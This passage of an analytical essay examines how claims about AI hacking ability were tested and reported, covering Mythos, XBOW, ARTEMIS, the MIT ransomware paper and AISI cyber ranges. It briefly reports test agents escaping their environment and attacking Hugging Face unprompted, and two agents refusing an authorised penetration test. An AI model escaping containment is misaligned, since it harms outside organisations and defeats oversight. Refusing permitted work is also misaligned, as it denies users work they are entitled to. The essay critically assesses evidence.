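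Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automated review. That is far fewer than a two-thirds false alarm rate would produce, so the skeptical rounds, the ordinary code or both must have reduced the false alarms. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 most promising findings with the help of coding assistants, and Fort wrote that "a number" were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the project's security team was investigating a memory flaw about 26 years old. The computing for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100.

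This is the best evidence for Fort's side, because nobody told the model where to look. It shows that a very cheap model in a suitable scaffold can find new flaws in a large, well-studied program. The scanner's precision is unknown, because Fort did not say how many of the 30 to 40 were wrong, and AISLE hadn't checked the hundreds ranked below them. Fort also expected this simple scanner to miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main product had found. The price ratio with Mythos, up to 800 to 1, is based on token prices rather than the cost per confirmed flaw, and it uses a guessed price for Mythos.

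Nobody has published an experiment in which Mythos and a cheap model search the same code on the same budget and the same people check the results. Without one, the dispute is partly about which task matters. Fort conceded that Mythos might be better than other models at writing exploits, but argued that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws. Cheng and colleagues wrote that exploit-writing worried Anthropic most when it restricted the model. Fort's results therefore weaken the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, but they are little help in judging whether Anthropic was right to restrict it.

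Each company's conclusion also suited its business. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. Semgrep found that language models work best when a conventional filter picks the targets first, a result it admitted was "not unwelcome". Vidoc ended by explaining why customers need what it sells. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* called the AISLE and Vidoc tests "independent", but they were independent only of Anthropic. AISLE did publish its transcripts, and Semgrep its test materials, so readers can inspect the prompts and see how much help the models had.

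The exclusivity did not last in any case. In August 2026 the security company Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in the programming language PHP that let outsiders take over websites, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Both models are much newer and stronger than the ones Fort tested, so the discovery shows how fast the large developers caught up but doesn't show that small models were enough in April.

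### GPT-4 and the 87%

A result from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois had started an argument about baselines two years earlier. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent using GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of one-day vulnerabilities, while every other model and scanner tested exploited none. One-day vulnerabilities are publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched.

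GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five tries, with a success rate of 40% per try. It had the public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions it exploited only one flaw, or 7%, which the abstract states plainly.

The 0% for existing tools is the weakest of the comparisons. Fang and colleagues used two free scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, but could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. They also wrote that the scanners cannot exploit vulnerabilities autonomously. A buyer learns little from a zero given to tools that can't attempt the task. The other models were GPT-3.5 and eight open models, all much weaker than GPT-4, so the test included no model of similar ability.

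Fang and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4 exploit at $8.80, counting failed tries, and called that 2.8 times cheaper than human labor. No human expert took part in the comparison. They got the human figure of $25 by assuming that an expert who earns $50 an hour would need 30 minutes.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that most of the flaws were simple ones in web software and that working exploits were easy to find with a search engine. The agent could search the web, and if it found and adapted an exploit, the right baseline would have been a beginner with the same search results. Fang and colleagues had noted that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 still exploited 9 of those 11. This answers the worry that GPT-4 had memorized the exploits, but not Rohlf's objection, because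 the agent could have looked them up online.

Rohlf's objection doesn't explain why the other models scored zero under the same conditions. Using a public exploit correctly is also a real ability that many attackers rely on. The claim in the paper's title has since become true of stronger models on harder flaws. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos gained full control of the engine with 21 of them, and Cheng and colleagues reported that it devised one technique an expert had dismissed as too complex.

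However, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeated the 87% figure without mentioning the five tries or the descriptions, and called the two free scanners "commercial".

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) offers a better comparison with people. Lin and colleagues let AI agents and ten paid professionals attack the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, and ran two versions of it for 16 hours, but counted only the first ten hours. They scored each flaw by its severity and by the skill needed to find and exploit it.

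| Participant | Rank of 15 | Reports | Valid | Score | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | Not reported |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | Not reported |

The ARTEMIS paper's abstract says that ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. Both statements are true, but they describe different versions. The version that beat nine professionals came second overall and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half of its reports were wrong.

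Neither price includes supervision. A team member watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and university staff also monitored the network. On the other hand, the $60 comes from average American salaries. Lin and colleagues actually paid each participant a flat $2,000, while the better version of ARTEMIS cost $944 for its 16-hour run.

The second-place finish doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. That version would also have come second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. But the formula had no penalty for false reports, which helped the agents. About 97% of the professionals' 71 reports were valid, and eight of the ten people made no false reports.

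The study also included the older baselines that vendors tend to leave out. Three scaffolds ran the same model, GPT-5, and scored 53.2, 38.6 and 19.4, so the software around the model mattered. Part of the difference may come from how long each one kept working, because Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code and MAPTA, another agent, refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early.

People and agents missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control page that required clicking around in a browser. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same page and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Modern browsers refused to load the server's login page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that ignored the warning.

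Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical tests and that a real engagement usually lasts one to two weeks. The university's staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have escaped detection. The best professional had studied the network before the timed test began. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to how today's agents would do against the same ten people.

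### Claims to be first

A claim to be first uses every earlier discovery as its baseline, including those the company has never heard of. In November 2024 Google Project Zero made such a claim, with several qualifiers, about a SQLite flaw found by Big Sleep. To the team's knowledge, no AI agent had previously been publicly shown to find a new, exploitable memory-safety flaw (one in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't) in widely used software.

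Each qualifier in Google's claim excludes someone else's work. Days before Google's post, Karger's *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* (2024) reported that the startup ZeroPath had been finding flaws with an AI tool since July. Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) had covered another such tool, Vulnhuntr, that October. Most of the flaws they described were of different kinds from Google's, such as login bypasses, so they don't contradict its claim.

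Two other discoveries come closer to contradicting Google's claim. A different team at Google had reported a memory flaw in OpenSSL on September 16, a few weeks before Big Sleep's find, according to Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024). The AI wrote the test program but an ordinary fuzzer triggered the flaw, so it doesn't count as a discovery by an "AI agent". The security researcher Alfredo Ortega has the strongest case. In *Re*, an August 2024 message to a public security mailing list, he described a memory flaw in the OpenBSD kernel that a language model from the French company Mistral had helped find months earlier. Ortega called the software a "simple tool", so Google's claim may still hold if "agent" means a system that plans its own steps and uses tools. That claim is much narrower than the headline of Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, although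 the article reports Ortega's objection.

Google's post also compared Big Sleep with existing tools, and SecurityWeek put the comparison in its headline, *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. Fuzzing did miss the flaw, but largely because it hadn't been run on the vulnerable code. Google's researchers explained that one standard SQLite fuzzing setup left out the affected feature, and another used an older version of the code that didn't contain the flaw. The researchers also tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing and failed, which was a fairer test, though they admitted that their fuzzer was poorly suited to a text-based language like SQL.

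The same caution applies to a flaw's age, which vendors often use as an informal baseline. Anthropic advertised flaws that were 27, 17 and 16 years old, and AISLE advertised one that was 26. A flaw's age suggests that it was hard to find only if people kept looking in the right place. Age is better evidence of difficulty in FFmpeg's video decoder, which researchers had fuzzed heavily for years, than in an obscure part of a kernel, where a flaw may have lasted 26 years only because nobody had read the code.

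Others can broaden a careful claim after its author publishes it. When o3 found the Linux flaw in 2025, Heelan claimed only that this was, to Heelan's knowledge, the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of that kind. Five days later, *Linux Kernel SMB 0-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 Uncovered Using ChatGPT o3* (Mualem, 2025), a post for the security vendor Upwind, described it as the first previously unknown Linux kernel flaw discovered with a large language model, just below a button for booking a demo.

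## How journalists repeated and corrected the claims

Five days after Heelan made a careful claim, Upwind restated it more broadly. News outlets have also broadened vendors' claims, though some added facts that the vendors had played down. The changes are easy to trace when the original claim is public, as it was for Anthropic's count of more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities.

### From ten thousand flaws to ten thousand CVEs

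In its May update, Anthropic gave separate counts of high- and critical-severity flaws: more than ten thousand that its partners had found in their own software, and "what it estimates are 6,202" that Mythos had found in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported the two counts separately, while The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* and Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) merged them.

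| Outlet | Its wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | "6,202 were high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" | Mythos's estimate became a fact |
| The Next Web | "10,000+ critical flaws across 1,000 open-source projects" | The partners' flaws moved to open-source software, and "high- or critical-severity" became "critical" |
| Daily Security Review | "10,000+ CVEs" | Vulnerabilities became CVEs, and they moved to open-source software here too |

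Dropping "estimates" mattered because reviewers had already checked some of Mythos's ratings. Help Net Security reported that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real, but omitted that reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% as both real and severe. A reader who applied the 90% figure to all 6,202 findings would expect about 5,600 severe flaws, while Anthropic projected nearly 3,900.

The Next Web wrote that "of those" ten thousand, 1,726 had passed validation and 97 had patches. Both numbers came from the open-source scan, which covered flaws of every severity and had been running for a few months. A reader would conclude that people had confirmed 17% of the ten thousand, but Anthropic had published no such figure for its partners' flaws. The Next Web was more careful than Anthropic in calling the ten thousand "candidates". Anthropic had called them vulnerabilities without explaining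 who had checked them.

Daily Security Review's use of "CVEs" was the worst of the changes, because only 88 of the open-source flaws had a public advisory of any kind on the day of the update. The outlet also described all ten thousand flaws as high or critical, then listed only 6,202 of them that way. It divided 97 patches by 1,094 confirmed serious flaws to calculate that less than 9% had been patched, but some of those patches were for milder flaws. Anthropic's figures for severe flaws were 75 patches for 530 reports, or 14%, so the mistake made maintainers look slower than they were.

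Anthropic's opening made it easy to merge the two counts. There, Anthropic credited "we and our approximately 50 partners" with the ten thousand, and it attributed them all to the partners only several paragraphs later. Someone who read only the opening could not have known that the 6,202 were in addition to the ten thousand.

### Coverage of XBOW's rank

XBOW's announcement of June 2025 also gave reporters most of what they needed, including the fact that the ranking covered only the US, the role of human review and the outcomes of the reports. Bloomberg kept the national limit in its headline, *One of the Best Hackers in the Country is an AI Bot* (2025). TechSpot (2025) dropped it and described HackerOne's board as a ranking of "the world's most effective bug hunters", mentioning the US only in an embedded post by XBOW. Waisman did claim first place globally that August, so TechSpot's description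 was more accurate than its evidence could show. TechSpot also presented XBOW's 85% score on "novel challenges" as validation, without mentioning that XBOW had commissioned the challenges.

TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* (2025) specified that the ranking was for the US but stated as fact that the system was autonomous. It called the result the first documented case of an autonomous system outperforming human experts on a large scale, then reported that XBOW's staff had reviewed the findings before submission. Readers could work out what had happened only if they noticed the tension between these two statements.

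TechRepublic's reporting on XBOW's accuracy was less reliable. It wrote that the accuracy had "impressed security professionals" but quoted none, and it offered the outcome tally as support. That tally is consistent with an accuracy rate anywhere from 41% to 72%, and TechRepublic didn't calculate one. It also listed 36 vulnerabilities as "considered applicable", omitting the "not" from XBOW's report and presenting rejections as successes.

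The Donut (2025), a news digest, misread the 45% of findings awaiting resolution as another example of security teams "struggling to keep up with AI-assisted cyberattacks". XBOW's reports weren't attacks, and XBOW had explained that many of the open ones belonged to unpaid programs that planned no further action. The Donut also placed all 1,060 reports within 90 days, a period XBOW had used only for its severity ratings.

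Two outlets questioned the claim of autonomy. In Futurism's *AI Seizes Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers*, Al-Sibai attributed "fully autonomous" to the company and warned that such claims are often "more complicated in reality". The warning was sound, but the supporting detail, that people vetted the findings, came from another outlet. CyberScoop did its own reporting. It contrasted XBOW's claim of "no human input" with the manual work of sorting through programs' rules, and it got de Moor to describe where people stepped in. Its story was the most useful of the group, despite an error about XBOW's reputation score.

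### The skeptical headlines about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, some outlets signaled in their headlines that they were repeating a claim. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* used "apparently" and put the phrase about every major operating system in quotation marks. Tom's Hardware also used quotation marks in its first headline, preserved in a repost on the social media app Damus, but added in its own words that Mythos had sparked a "race to fix critical bugs". Others were more excited. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quoted a commentator who called the model a "stunning advance" with profound geopolitical implications.

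Later that week Tom's Hardware called Mythos "a sales pitch" in a headline and reported that the claims of thousands of severe flaws relied on "just 198 manual reviews". That number was correct, and readers needed it. The subheading went much further, stating that many of the bugs were in older software "or are impossible to exploit". Tom's Hardware supported this with an FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic itself had called hard to exploit, some Linux flaws that Mythos had failed to exploit, and a mention, without figures, of an analysis by the Linux company Red Hat. A flaw that one model failed to exploit may still be exploitable, and a few examples can't support a claim about "many" of thousands of bugs.

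The same article also compared the wrong numbers. It cited a test in which Mythos caused about 600 crashes and ten severe failures, and said this was "not exactly thousands of devastating exploits". Anthropic had run that test to compare its models with one another, and the figure of thousands came from its wider search for flaws. The article's final verdict, "part-marketing, part-truth", is fairer than its headline.

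The Decoder also overstated the results when it announced that the "myth" of Mythos was crumbling as "small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs". In AISLE's test, Fort gave the models the relevant functions, so they didn't hunt for anything. Vidoc's test used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open. Someone who read the whole article would have been better informed than most, because it explained these details, included the false alarms on patched code, and noted that the two tests did not dispute Mythos's overall performance.

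The Decoder also repeated a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If the report was right, Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict the model as well as the safety reason it gave, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

In June Schneier complained that many outlets had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic, so much that people took Mythos's superiority at finding flaws as common knowledge, and said this superiority was "just not true". He named no outlets and cited no test. A reader, Chris Drake, pointed out that Schneier couldn't know that without the data he was accusing Anthropic of withholding. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with Lie, is easier to defend because it argues only that outsiders couldn't judge the model without its false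 alarm rate.

According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found over ten times more vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos than it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder or improved its tools between the two releases, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Still, an increase that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that Mythos was no better at all than older models.

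Schneier's claim is easier to defend when Mythos is compared with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos by May, and in July CyberScoop cited early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, might match Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models in cybersecurity. There would have been little to object to if Schneier had written that Mythos's lead was small and shrinking.

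The skeptical headlines were better supported than the claim of "10,000+ CVEs", but not clearly better supported than the April headlines they were correcting. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities has held up, at least as a count of real flaws, and nobody has shown that many of them are impossible to exploit.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

The sharpest correction was of an inflated claim about criminals' use of AI. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 came from "AI-enabled" groups. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked in a cybersecurity program at MIT's Sloan business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI software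 for measuring cyber risk.

Siegel and colleagues got the percentage by labeling eight groups as AI-enabled and counting every attack by those groups:

| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
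| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security vendor's post on detecting the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security vendor's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security vendor's report calling the group AI-powered |
| Total | 2,272 | |

This method would be wrong even if all the labels were right. If one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to write one email, all 815 of the group's attacks would count as AI-enabled.

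The labels were also poorly supported. Gooding (2025) reported in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the cited government advisories mentions AI. Removing the four groups whose labels rest on those advisories leaves 565 attacks, or 20% of the total. The source cited for Akira was a forecast for the year after the data ended. Judging by the sources' titles, only the one cited for FunkSec described a group already using AI, and FunkSec accounted for 2.6% of the attacks.

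The wording of the 80% claim grew stronger as it was repeated, starting in the paper itself. The data section attributed the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", but the summary stated that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. The program's own publication, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025), announced that 80% of attacks "are now powered by AI". MIT Sloan then ran an article whose wording, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, was "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Notaspampeanas reposted much of the article's text in *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, preserving the wording that MIT Sloan later removed.

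Trade outlets repeated the statistic. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers that it "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive, real-world data. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that adversaries "used AI 80.8% of the time". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025) made the boldest claim. It treated attacks by unlabeled groups as attacks known to be free of AI, which Siegel and colleagues had not shown either.

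Kevin Beaumont, who had criticized Anthropic's espionage report for its lack of technical traces, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that he monitored many of those groups and knew this was false. He also pointed out that the paper called Emotet AI-driven, although that malware had been gone for years. Siegel and colleagues had also listed WannaCry among their examples of AI-powered attacks. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped that worm in 2017, said he burst out laughing at the paper's title and even harder at its methodology.

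Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, added that MIT's program is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on working papers. The paper urged organizations to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, and Safe Security sells AI products for that purpose. Readers who saw the MIT name could easily have assumed that independent academics had reviewed the work.

MIT took the paper offline by October 31, 2025, and said in a note that it was updating the paper after "some recent reviews". Siegel said its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", although the paper had already reported a measurement to two decimal places. MIT Sloan also edited its article. The current version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has a note about removing references to a working paper, but doesn't include the number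 or the reasons people objected to it.

Not all the outlets that had repeated the 80% figure acknowledged doing so. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), by the same writer as its earlier story, reported that "several outlets" had cited the paper but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them. It also cited the rejection of the figure by Google's AI search assistant as evidence against it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* described that assistant as automatically checking information. The assistant summarizes search results, which isn't the same as checking facts, and it may have been repeating the critics.

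Later attacks have made some of the critics' statements out of date. Gooding quoted Beaumont as saying he had "never seen" an AI ransomware incident. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described an attack in which, according to the security company Sysdig, one hacker used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack run partly by a person and partly by AI, the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Baciu thanked Martin Zugec for contributing to the research. A year earlier, Zugec had complained to Gooding's readers about the industry's "obsession with fictional threats". These later cases don't support the 80% figure. If AI had driven most ransomware in 2023 and 2024, Bitdefender would probably have investigated such a case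 before late 2026.

Similar numbers still appear in headlines. *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, October 2026) presented the 84% as a share of attacks in its headline, although the article opened by explaining that it was a share of surveyed victims. If a company suffered five attacks and one involved AI, it would count fully toward the share of victims, but only one of its five attacks would count toward the share of attacks. Victims also often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) avoided both problems by giving the figure as a share of victims and attributing the claim to them.

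### Why the errors spread

Reporters could have caught most of these errors by reading the original documents closely. Anthropic's post separated the two counts, XBOW's post included the word "not", and the eight groups' attacks add up to 2,272. Deadlines and copying from other outlets probably caused more of the mistakes than secrecy did.

The embargo made the claims harder to check, because reporters couldn't look up the ten thousand flaws or ask the engineers responsible for each one whether it was serious. Skeptics couldn't either, which may be why Tom's Hardware relied so heavily on a handful of published bugs.

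Few outsiders could test Mythos, and many who could were in the security business. Anthropic called XBOW "an independent security platform" when quoting its praise for the model, and The Next Web also quoted XBOW. Anthropic doesn't own XBOW, but XBOW sells AI hacking software. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanning, was less flattering. It reported that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% from one run to the next, so two honest testers could give a reporter different counts for the same code.

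Reporters who looked for a second opinion often got it from a competitor. The Decoder drew its case against Mythos from AISLE and Vidoc. CyberScoop's sources on XBOW included the founders of Bugcrowd and of DreadNode, which builds AI for offensive security. Excluding such sources would rule out many people who understand the subject. CyberScoop instead named each person's company and explained what it does, so that readers could take the person's commercial interest into account.

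## How analysts weigh the claims when judging AI's hacking ability

Readers who know that a source sells hacking software still have to decide how much to believe its claims. Some analysts would hardly believe them at all. They reason that vendors choose which results to publish and would announce a success whether their system was strong or middling. If so, an announcement is weak evidence of the system's strength and should hardly change anyone's opinion of it.

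### The argument for discounting

Probability theory expresses this argument exactly through the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the system is strong divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is middling. Multiplying a reader's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The table uses invented percentages for three kinds of evidence and assumes a reader who thinks a new system has a 30% chance of being strong, or odds of 3 to 7.

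| Evidence | Chance if strong | Chance if middling | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An announcement nobody can check | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| An announcement that customers could easily refute | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 67% |
| A pass in an outsider's hard test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 89% |

The skeptics assume the case in the first row, and their conclusion follows from it. Even in that case, the reader's belief rises slightly rather than falls. Anyone who thinks less of a system because its maker boasts about it needs a further argument, for example that the vendor must know the system's failure rate and would probably have published it if it were low.

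But vendors don't control all the evidence. Curl's maintainers published their own verdicts on Mythos's reports, and some demonstrations are incidents that a vendor wouldn't stage as marketing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lbath and colleagues report that no human had directed the agents to these targets, and that Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently confirmed the attacks.

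With enough attempts, even a poor system will find some flaw somewhere, but there are tasks it would fail however often it tried. Success at one of those tasks is better evidence of ability. Outsiders can recognize such a task only by seeing other systems fail at it, so a vendor's claim deserves less skepticism when it includes other systems' results on the same task.

A claim that others can check also carries more weight, because a vendor that exaggerates it risks exposure. OpenSSL could have contradicted AISLE's claim to have found all 12 flaws in a release, but confirmed it. The risk is small, however, if nobody checks. XBOW said program owners had confirmed every submission, and although its own tally contradicted this, TechRepublic cited the tally as evidence of XBOW's accuracy.

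### What the skeptics doubt

The critic who examined XBOW's rank in early 2026 called AI startups' press releases lies, often written to mislead people outside the industry. The critic's best argument was that if XBOW's rank had meant what many observers inferred, AI companies should have dominated bug bounties after another year of better models, but mostly the same freelancers were still on top.

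Turning a vague claim into a prediction is a good way to test it, but this result is ambiguous. Many of the freelancers used AI by then, and the critic's impression that they still did most of the work themselves was based on public statements and private conversations. Announcements about mathematics and drug discovery also reminded the critic of XBOW. These claims shouldn't all be discounted equally, because other mathematicians can check a published proof, while most of XBOW's reports are hidden.

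A penetration tester who reviewed the case against Mythos a few months later thought it was probably much better than other models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but not at hacking in general, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well for less money. Skeptics had cited benchmarks on which the two models tied. The tester replied that these covered puzzles, network break-ins and known flaws, so a tie couldn't refute a claim about unknown ones.

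That reply is sound, but it also limits what the reviewer's own evidence can show. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained full control with one or two of the 41 browser flaws, far fewer than Mythos. Those flaws were also already known, so the result supports the claim about writing exploits but not the one about finding flaws. For finding flaws, the reviewer relied mainly on a benchmark from XBOW, which sells AI hacking software.

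The reviewer also noted that Schneier appears, from LinkedIn, to advise AISLE, whose test he had cited when calling Mythos hype. Schneier's position had hardened over time. In April he and Lie said outsiders couldn't judge the model, but in June he said it was "just not true" that the model was better at finding flaws.

The April essay, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Anthropic's successes there are therefore weak evidence about medical devices or factory controls. Schneier and Lie didn't find this reassuring, because an attacker who knows such equipment well could supply the knowledge the model lacks.

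Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, aims his skepticism more at the industry's warnings than at its products. His *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026) is a mock newsletter about "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), a security term for scares that vendors spread to sell things. Its "wise words for the week" include the investor Charles Munger's remark that incentives determine outcomes and Mandy Rice-Davies's "Well he would, wouldn't he?", which sums up the argument for discounting vendors' claims.

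The newsletter made two serious points about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first was that malware researchers have tested malicious software on machines cut off from the internet since about 2009 to 2011, yet Anthropic was only now promising to make this its default. An AI agent that reaches the internet from a test has therefore shown some ability, but its developer may also have made the escape easier than it should have been. Martin's second point was that nobody with cybersecurity experience had contributed to METR's investigation. If so, METR's confirmation deserves less weight than its independence suggests, though Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own records.

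Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reported that Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. This objection doesn't apply to a claim that names a flaw and comes with a working exploit.

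Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, since they need machines found essentially only in data centers. His argument is about hardware, so it is compatible with the models being very good at hacking. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who works for the security vendor SentinelOne, complained that people were using security incidents as an excuse for predictions of doom, but he called the incidents worth taking seriously. Neither man denied that the agents had broken into real systems.

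### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has no hacking product to sell. It designs its own tests and reports which models fail them. Its hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts |
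| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The Last Ones is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete it. Mythos averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These outside results, which include the seven attempts Mythos failed to complete, support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance.

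AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks, because the test network had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model started with access to it, and nothing penalized the model for setting off alarms.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results from a newer version of Mythos. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment that no model had solved before. This is some evidence against Schneier and Lie's guess that Mythos would struggle outside familiar software. However, it is only one simulation, and the earlier version had got stuck on the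 ordinary office computers in it.

The same post describes a longer trend in the length of tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert needs. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did too well for the test to measure their limits. On every attempt, Mythos completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

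AISI warned that six long tasks are a small sample and that its trend line isn't a prediction, but the trend still affects how to read an announcement. In the calculation above, the reader started with a 30% chance that a new system was strong. Someone who knows how quickly recent models have improved should start with a higher chance for a new model from a leading developer.

By December AISI had removed some of the weaknesses of its April test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. SpecterOps, a private company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The models began without a password, and AISI gave them only the goal of obtaining a secret that gives control of the research department's Windows machines. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools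 to reach it.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports the time and money spent per run, which vendors usually omit. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are just as informative, because they show that the range was too hard for a slightly older model. This case is close to the third row of the table of invented percentages, which describes a hard test that a middling system would probably fail.

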